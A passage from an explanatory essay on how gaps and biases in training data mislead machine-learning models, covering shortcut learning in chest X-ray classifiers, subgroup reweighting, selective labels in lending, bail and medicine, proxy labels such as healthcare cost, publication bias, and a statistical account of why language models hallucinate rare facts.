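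AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both places together, but ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. When the model was tested on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

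Zech and colleagues then tested the shortcut directly. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases divided between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
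| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model scored higher on the usual test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. Its scores in Indiana are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but they certainly did not rise along with the others.

Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid this. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a model could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images themselves.

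The first COVID-19 detectors often had an even worse gap, because their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Neither source supplied both positive and negative images, so any difference between the sources predicted COVID-19 perfectly. On images from hospitals in Spain, the system lost half its predictive performance.

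To see what the model was using, DeGrave and colleagues took one positive and one negative image and swapped only the small markers that show the patient's left or right side. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. They found that some shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned, also worked in the Spanish images. A good score at a second hospital is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same shortcut may work there.

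Treatment can also create a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A diagnostic tool should work better on patients without drains, since they are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

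Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on both images and medical reports, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of the drain shortcut inside the model, and it was overconfident. It is hard to know how reassuring the small gap is, because a program had supplied the drain labels for the patients without collapsed lungs. The researchers checked five of those patients' images by eye and found that the program had missed a drain in three.

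Other missing combinations involve the diseases themselves. Seriously ill patients often have several conditions at once, so a model may learn to predict one from the signs of another. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a program that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. When the researchers added a lung mass to normal X-rays, the recent model Ark+ ranked the images 20 to 58 percentiles higher for the other diseases too. The other large models in the test relied on such shortcuts more than Ark+ did.

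Some of that rise may be correct. For most of the diseases it added, the editing program also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images, so a model that then predicted an enlarged heart was sometimes right. But the enlarged hearts do not explain why adding fluid to the lungs would raise the predicted probability of a hernia.

Cooke and colleagues next trained a model on NIH images together with edited copies, which supplied the missing single-disease cases. For hernias, its AUC was 0.92 on NIH images and 0.90 on images from a Spanish hospital, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 for a model trained on the real images alone. The editing program was trained on another hospital's X-rays, so it could add information that the NIH images lacked. But each edit added only one disease, which left too few examples of diseases occurring together, and the new model tended to underpredict a disease when another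 was present.

Even a model that ranks patients well at a new hospital can fail there in use. Developers choose a threshold for turning scores into diagnoses, usually with data from the original hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a model's average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 when it moved from NIH images to another hospital's. With the old threshold, however, it detected only 0.8% of patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4%. A better model design may not solve this problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several designs across public collections and concludes that the loss of performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the design.

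### When balance matters

Balancing the groups in the training data may reduce errors caused by missing examples. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* by training X-ray models on sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They kept the number of images of each disease equal for the two sexes and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

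Models trained on images from one sex did consistently worse on the other. When only 25% of the images came from one sex, the average AUC for patients of that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex. This is what one would expect if performance improves quickly with a group's first examples and then levels off.

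Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that the mix of groups in the training data often makes no difference. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and retrained the last layer on eleven mixes, from 0% to 100% of a given group. One chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the retraining data contained only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the retraining data left that source out. Alloula and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which performance on medical images of women stayed flat or fell as the share of women in the training data rose.

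The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from more examples. Groups that were rare in the first round of training did not reliably gain, and neither did groups on which the model initially performed badly. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns each image into a list of numbers called a latent representation. If images of sick patients from two groups have similar representations, and so do images of healthy patients, what the network's last layer learns from one group will also work for the other.

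They prove a version of this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two groups, among patients with the same diagnosis, in the probability that the list falls in any given set of values. Two models that share the same representation, and differ only in the mix used to train the last layer, then satisfy

$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

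The left side is the difference between their accuracies on group $a$, and the last term is the difference between their overall accuracies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by one percentage point, changing the mix can alter the group's accuracy by at most five points. A large $\varepsilon$ does not prove that the mix matters, but in the experiments it generally did when $\varepsilon$ was large.

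In one test, a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many red digits it was trained on, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. But its accuracy on high digits dropped sharply when the retraining data contained few of them, because a model can't learn that 7 is odd from pictures of 1 and 3. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, $\sigma_g$ is close to zero for the colours and large for the digits.

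This also partly reconciles the X-ray results. Larrazabal and colleagues retrained the whole network, and their all-male training sets contained no X-rays of women. In Alloula and colleagues' main experiments, the model had already been trained on data from both sexes, and only its last layer was retrained. When they trained whole networks, the effects of the mix were up to ten times as strong. If sex matters in every scan, it is still unclear why including more women did not help in some studies.

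Developers can use the measure to decide what data to collect. For two large radiology models, Alloula and colleagues predicted that balancing the type of view or procedure would matter more than balancing sex or ethnicity, and it did, by two or three percentage points. But the method needs enough examples to measure the separation, and the estimate tends to be too high for small groups. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their results as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

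### Reweighting the examples

Developers who cannot collect more data can make the existing examples count differently. Importance weighting multiplies the penalty for each example by its group's share of the target population, divided by the group's share of the training data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of 1,000 training examples and 20% of the target population. Its 50 examples each get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the other 950 get 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The weighted average penalty now estimates the right quantity, but 50 people are standing in for 200, and anything odd about them counts four times. The effective sample size measures the resulting loss of precision:

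$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{50 \times 4^2 + 950 \times 0.842^2} \approx 679$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. The 1,000 weighted examples carry about as much information as 679 equally weighted ones.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show that with a finite amount of data it is better to correct only part of the way. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the total weight that the group receives. Their best value is

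$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{target}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{training}}$$

The two $\pi$s are the group's shares of the target population and of the training data, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The best $\gamma$ is larger when the group has few examples, because heavy weights are then risky, and when the same rule suits both groups, because the correction is then less necessary. As examples of both groups accumulate, the best $\gamma$ approaches zero, which gives full weighting. In the example above, $\gamma = 1/2$ would give the group 12.5% of the total weight, or 2.5 per example, and raise the effective sample size to about 894. Developers can choose $\gamma$ by trying several values on validation data.

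Asiaee and Aryan tested an extreme case with census records. The training set had 500 people, of whom only 1% were women, while the target population was half women. Full weighting made those 500 records about as informative as 20. The fully weighted model predicted income correctly for 81.3% of people on average, compared with 82.1% without weighting, and its results varied far more from run to run. Partial weighting reached 82.3%. When the mismatch was milder, full and partial weighting differed by only about 0.3 points, so the main benefit of partial weighting is that it avoids the damage heavy weights can do.

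The method assumes that the developers know each person's group and each group's share of the target population. It also assumes that the people in the data are typical of their groups. If a hospital recorded only its sickest young women, extra weight would make the system treat all young women as though they were that sick.

When the training data do not record group membership, developers can look for the training examples that harm performance. Jain and colleagues estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the model on each validation example, then remove the training examples that most hurt the groups with the worst results. On the celebrity photographs, this raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6%, the same as reweighting achieved with full knowledge of the groups. A version that finds the groups automatically reached 76.0%. Like Lakkaraju and colleagues'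 search method, this version assumes that failures cluster. Jain and colleagues point out that for any imperfect classifier, one could define a "group" consisting entirely of its mistakes.

Rolf and colleagues found across their five datasets that weighting helped most when a group's share of the training data was very small, but it helped less than a well-chosen mix of examples would have. Weighting cannot help a group with no examples, since the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero. The developers then have to collect examples from that group, as companies selling face recognition did after an audit exposed their errors, or hope that the group is similar enough to the others for the same rule to work.

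## Outcomes that are unrecorded or replaced by a stand-in

A bank knows what every loan applicant earned and owed, but it can observe repayment, which a credit model has to predict, only for the people who got a loan. Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe. A court sees whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released him, and a hospital has test results only for patients a doctor chose to test. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes the same problem in child welfare agencies, which learn some outcomes only for the reports that staff decided to investigate.

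### What the recorded cases leave open

In an invented example, 100 loan applicants have files showing the same income, debts and job. A loan officer talks to each of them and lends to the 60 whose plans sound realistic. Three of the 60 (5%) default. Of the 40 she turned away, 16 would have defaulted, so the default rate for all 100 would have been 19%. A model trained on the bank's files can learn only the 5% rate, because the files don't record what she heard.

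Let $Y=1$ mean default, $X$ the information in the file, and $R=1$ that the bank recorded an outcome. The model estimates $P(Y=1\mid X,R=1)$, while the bank wants $P(Y=1\mid X)$. The two are equal if, among people with the same $X$, the decision to lend was unrelated to who would default. In this case, the decision was strongly related to who would default, even among people with the same $X$.

Testing the model on held-back loans would confirm the 5%, because the available data cover only the people whom earlier decisions let through, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. The estimate is correct for the people the officer approves, so it does no harm while she keeps screening applicants. If the bank replaces her with the model, it will lend to all 100 and see nearly four times as many defaults as it expected.

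D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When the company's model rejected someone the loan officers had approved, the company could use the repayment records to check whether the officers had been too generous. When the model approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan, so the company couldn't tell whether the officers had turned away a good borrower.

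Without further assumptions, the recorded cases give only a range. If a bank records outcomes for a share $r$ of cases, and a share $m$ of those default, then

$$rm \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; rm + (1-r)$$

If 700 of 1,000 applicants get loans and 70 of those borrowers default, then $r = 0.7$ and $m = 0.1$. The default rate for all 1,000 would be 7% if none of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 37% if all of them would have. This range is $1-r$ wide however many cases there are, so a lender that approved only one applicant in five would face a range of 80 percentage points. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, make the same point about medicine, where the data can't rule out that all untested patients have the disease or that none do.

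A range that wide can still settle some comparisons. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to know whether a better system exists than the one in use. The method fills in each missing outcome with the current system's decision, which counts that system as right on all of those cases. Suppose the current system is wrong on 120 of the 700 recorded cases. A rival is wrong on 60 of them and disagrees with the current system on 40 of the 300 unrecorded ones. Even if the rival is wrong on all 40, it makes 100 mistakes against the current system's 120, so it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were.

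Liu and colleagues prove a stronger version for two groups of people. If the current system fails their test, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the gap in how often each group gets a given decision. The proof covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

### Learning from judges who disagree

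Judges in the same court often release very different shares of defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences to compare an algorithm with human judges, in a method called contraction. The method starts with the most lenient judge, because that judge's cases have the fewest missing outcomes.

In an invented example, a lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them failed to return to court. A stricter judge released 700 of 1,000, and 56 failed to return. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and researchers treat the riskiest 200 as though they had been detained. If 60 of those 200 failed to return, 30 failures remain among the other 700. At the stricter judge's release rate, the algorithm therefore allows 30 failures, compared with the judge's 56.

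The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, since otherwise the stricter judge may have had harder cases. Contraction also cannot test an algorithm that would release more than 90% of defendants, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained would have done if released. Those 100 stay detained in the test even though the algorithm might have released some of them, so contraction tests the algorithm as a second check on the lenient judge's decisions. It also produces no new labels, so it can show that a model trained on selective labels is poor but cannot fix it.

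Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use a randomised trial instead. For each case, chance determines whether the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation, and the judge then decides as usual. These figures are invented:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 637 | 690 |
| Released, misconduct | 63 | 60 |
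| Detained | 300 | 250 |

Random assignment gives both columns the same number of people who would offend if released, $K$, apart from chance differences. Judges without the tool detained $K-63$ of them, and judges with it detained $K-60$, which is three more. Of the $1000-K$ people who would not offend, judges without the tool detained $363-K$ and judges with it detained $310-K$, which is 53 fewer. Nobody can observe $K$, but it cancels out of both comparisons.

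This works if the recommendation affects a defendant only through the judge's decision, and if one defendant's release does not change what another does. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of a pretrial risk tool and found that the tool did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate.

An algorithm that decides alone is harder to assess, because it would release some people whom judges detained, and no trial has released them. D'Amour shows that if this group makes up 5% of cases, and both kinds of mistake count equally, comparing the algorithm with one set of human decisions leaves a range 10 percentage points wide for the difference in error rate between algorithm and judge. Combining both arms of a trial narrows the range somewhat. Even a wide range is enough to identify which makes fewer errors if it lies entirely on one side of zero. Ben-Michael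 and colleagues report that replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, led to worse decisions, though this is evidence about one court and the systems available at the time.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Sometimes the records contain an outcome for everyone, but those outcomes followed decisions that the new system is supposed to change. The best-known example comes from the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died.

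Every patient in the database had been admitted to hospital, so Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that any model trained on it had learned to predict death only among inpatients. Cooper and colleagues explicitly made the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk of dying at home.

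One of the project's programs produced rules that people could read, including a surprising one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Their best guess was that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often in intensive care. This treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below other patients'. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, state the same explanation as fact.

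Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home, but only 5% die after intensive care, and 11% of other patients die after ordinary hospital treatment. The database contains only the 5% and 11% rates, so a model trained on it will rank asthmatic patients as the safer group. If a hospital follows that ranking and sends 1,000 of them home, 200 will die instead of 50. The model would still do well on held-back records, because the asthmatic patients in those records also went to intensive care.

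The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. Caruana and his colleagues reasoned that if the rule-learning program had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had too. They knew ways to correct the network for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive especially aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression over the network for use on patients. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see and change its weight for asthma.

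Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients, and it did slightly better than logistic regression. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. The model's curve for heart rate was oddly shaped, so the researchers checked the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database used zero for both "normal" and "not measured".

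Deleting the asthma column would not have solved the problem. The model would then have predicted at best about the average risk for asthmatic patients, roughly 11% in the example, when their risk if sent home was 20%. Caruana also points out that the original pattern is correct for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment should use the 5%, but that figure is wrong for deciding who needs the treatment. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this problem "intervention effects" and lists it separately from selective labels, because filling in missing death records would not help. The records would still describe patients who received intensive care.

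### Cost in place of illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health needs, and many use an algorithm to choose the patients. No database records need directly, so developers have to predict something else. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial system that predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable proxy label for need, since sick people generally cost more, but it also depends on whether they get care.

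Outside researchers can seldom investigate this kind of choice. They can usually document a disparity but not trace its cause, because companies keep their algorithms private, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, had the system's scores, its input data, the label it predicted, and separate records of the patients' health. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

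Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Among those at the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against costs, the label it was trained on, would not have revealed the problem. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care reduced the health system's spending on them.

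The most quoted figure in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation rather than an actual algorithm. The researchers replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

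Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same inputs to predict different quantities. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than White patients. A label combining health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

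The new label is also a proxy, because a chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who rarely see a doctor will therefore look healthier than they are. The study partly addresses this by also examining signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure and poor control of diabetes, but those measurements exist only for patients who were tested.

The later paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that giving a model trained on a proxy label more information can worsen its predictions of the true outcome, although developers commonly assume that an extra input either helps or gets ignored. Suppose patients who live near a hospital average four chronic illnesses and $8,000 in yearly costs, while those far away average five illnesses and $6,000 (again, the figures are invented). A model given the distance will put nearby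 patients first, which improves its predictions of cost but worsens its choice of whom to help. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, once the other inputs are taken into account, it is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Applying the rule requires knowing the direction of the association with the true outcome, which can't be learned from a database that contains only the proxy.

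### Experiments that nobody published

The scientific literature is also a selective record of outcomes. Journals prefer results that show an effect, and researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. A model trained on the literature therefore has many examples of what worked and few of what didn't.

Selective publication of drug trials can be measured directly, because American companies register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the results whether or not a journal prints them. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, traced 74 registered trials. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, or 51%, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies and researchers left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and published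 three in line with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the 51 published trials appeared positive.

The formula for the range fails here because it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and 11 of them were not. With 51 of 74 trials published and 48 of those apparently positive, the formula puts the true rate of positive trials between 65% and 96%, but it was 51%. Some outcomes were missing and others had been substituted, and both problems made the drugs look better.

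Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, trained a model to predict which conditions would produce crystals of a certain family of compounds. A model trained only on successes could fit its data perfectly by predicting that every reaction works, so they added failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks. When they tried the resulting model on ingredients that nobody had tested before, 89% of its recommended reactions succeeded, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose.

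Adding failed experiments to the data does not fill every gap, because some experiments were never tried. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, found that 17% of the available amines, a type of ingredient in these reactions, appeared in 79% of the reported compounds. To test whether the popular choices worked better, they ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions. They found that popularity was unrelated to success and that chemists had mostly been repeating each other's choices. Models trained on the small random dataset did better than models trained on larger sets of experiments that people had chosen.

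For the same reason, a robotic laboratory that logs every run would record its failures but could still have large gaps in its data. If its software picks experiments that resemble published successes, the log will mostly contain results from the same small region of possible experiments. Some runs need to be chosen at random, or at least deliberately chosen to be unfamiliar.

### Can experts or causal methods repair the records?

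Statisticians and experts can often correct for these gaps, provided they know something that the data do not contain.

The standard statistical correction is to reweight the examples, as with under-represented groups. If a bank approves half the applicants with a certain kind of file, each approved one counts double. This gives the right answer if the file contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, which Liu and colleagues call "missing at random", and if every kind of applicant had a real chance of approval, which they call "strict overlap". The bank can check the second condition by looking for kinds of applicant that it never approves, but it can't check the first from the files, because they don't record what the loan officer heard.

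The second condition often fails in practice. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often do not work for selective labels, even when the file contains everything relevant. If the bank refuses everybody with a recent bankruptcy, there are no approved applicants of that kind to give extra weight. They propose that where experienced decision-makers consistently make the same choice about a type of case, the model can treat that choice as the missing label. The developers then have to know that the experts are right when they agree. If the officers all share a mistaken belief about people who have been bankrupt, the method will turn that belief into training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise this danger, and also suggest using the same approach to check whether a model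 trained on such records is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory.

Disagreement between decision-makers can also help fill in missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an applicant whom one loan officer refuses might have got a loan from another. If the bank assigns files to officers at random, the outcomes of loans approved by generous officers give some evidence about the people whom strict officers refuse. The method requires knowing how the bank assigns files, and without further assumptions it reveals little about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

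Balachandar and colleagues use public health statistics. In an invented example, a hospital tests 20% of its patients for a disease and 10% of the tests are positive, while surveys show that 3% of all such patients have it. The tested patients account for two percentage points of that 3%. The remaining point comes from the 80% who were not tested, so 1.25% of them have the disease. Without the surveys, the share of untested patients with the disease could be anything from zero to 100%.

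Balachandar and colleagues estimate which untested patients are at risk by adding a second assumption, that at least one recorded characteristic, such as height, does not affect who gets tested among people with the same risk. They tried the approach on breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, most of whom would not normally have been offered screening. The model's risk estimates predicted later diagnoses, and its findings about who gets tested matched public health policy. Its conclusions were less plausible when the model did not use the known cancer rate. But that rate has to describe the same kind of people as the data, and volunteers for a health study tend to be healthier than the general public.

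In the pneumonia case, the doctors could tell at once that the asthma rule was dangerous, but not how dangerous. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the model's curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The expert would still have to decide how much to raise it, and the database has no data to base that on because no patient in it had been sent home.

The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. In the earlier example, the bank refused 300 of 1,000 applicants and knew only that the overall default rate lay between 7% and 37%. If it lends to a random 50 of the 300, and 20 of them default, it can estimate that about 40% of the refused group would have defaulted. That puts the overall rate near 19%, give or take four points. The bank loses money on the loans that default, but it can limit the losses by keeping the loans small.

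Doctors can't do the same with pneumonia. Cooper and colleagues point out that sending patients home at random in a trial would be unethical, since some of the severely ill would die for lack of hospital care. They suggested instead randomising which doctors could consult the model, while leaving every doctor free to admit any patient. Ben-Michael and colleagues used much the same design with judges.

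## Rare facts and minority accounts in language models

Pretraining avoids the bank's problem of missing labels, but many facts appear only once or twice in the training text, and many more never appear. If the text mentions a retired teacher only in a single obituary, a model may not retain her date of birth, and it cannot work out her neighbour's birthday if nobody wrote about the neighbour.

When a model answers such a question with a plausible falsehood, researchers call the answer a hallucination. False statements in the training text are one cause, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that models would still hallucinate even if the training text contained none.

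### Why true sentences still lead to false answers

Their argument concerns what they call arbitrary facts, which answer questions that have one right answer and that nothing else in the data helps to predict. Knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the teacher's. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can apply to sentences it has never seen.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its data, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the method estimates a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. The reasoning is that if a sighting picked at random from the 100 had come last, it would have been of a new species only if it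 was one of those 20.

For text, the corresponding number is the singleton rate, $sr$, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If a collection contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once, then $sr = 0.2$. About 20% of further statements of the same kind would be about people whose birthdays are not in the collection. A model that imitates the text will state dates for these people too, because obituaries and encyclopedias state dates, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

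Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing an answer with the simpler task of judging one. They treat the model as a judge that accepts any date to which it gives a probability above 1/364. The judge faces a mixture of true statements and random wrong dates, half of each. For people missing from the data, no judge can do well. If it rejects every date it gets the true statements wrong, and if it accepts every date it gets the false ones wrong. Either way it errs on about $sr/2$ of the whole test. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model writes false answers at least about twice as often as it misjudges them, which brings the figure back to $sr$. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

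$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question drawn from the same mix as the training data. $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, and $\min_c|E_c|$ is the size of the smallest such set. The 2 is the number of acceptable responses, the right answer and "I don't know". $N$ is the number of training examples, and the term containing it accounts for chance in which examples entered the data.

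The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$, and equals the difference between their total probability under the model and how often they occur in the kind of text it was trained on.

With $sr = 0.2$, 364 wrong dates and $N$ = 100 million, the bound is

$$0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta$$

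A perfectly calibrated model would therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the lowest achievable rate. The bound is much weaker for small collections. With the same singleton rate, it falls below 8% for one million examples and below zero for 10,000, where it no longer constrains the error rate.

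Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model assigns too much total probability to its confident answers, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss, so training tends to remove the excess.

The theorem applies to calibrated base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would have a large $\delta$, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. Post-training can move a model in that direction.

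The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the proportions differ, though users who asked only about celebrities would presumably see fewer.

### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination changes with the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts repeated, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. As the singleton rate increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

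The slope is half what one would expect from the singleton rate alone. This is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns present their results as support for the general relationship, but did not check the inequality itself.

They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately made some models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions barely changed, whereas ordinary training would have kept slowly improving it.

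Miao and Kearns think this works because the model becomes more likely to produce facts it has learned well and less likely to produce uncertain ones. If so, the model produces rare facts less often but doesn't learn them any better. The effect also depends on timing. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training made hallucination worse, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for the method's value as a remedy.

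### How often a fact appears

A model may also fail to reproduce facts that appeared only a few times in its training data. Each appearance of a fact changes the model's parameters slightly, so a rare fact causes few changes, and later training on more common material may overwrite them. In their survey of this research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add that the settings people use to generate text often discard the least likely words, which may include the right word for a rare fact.

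Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect in the models of the time. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

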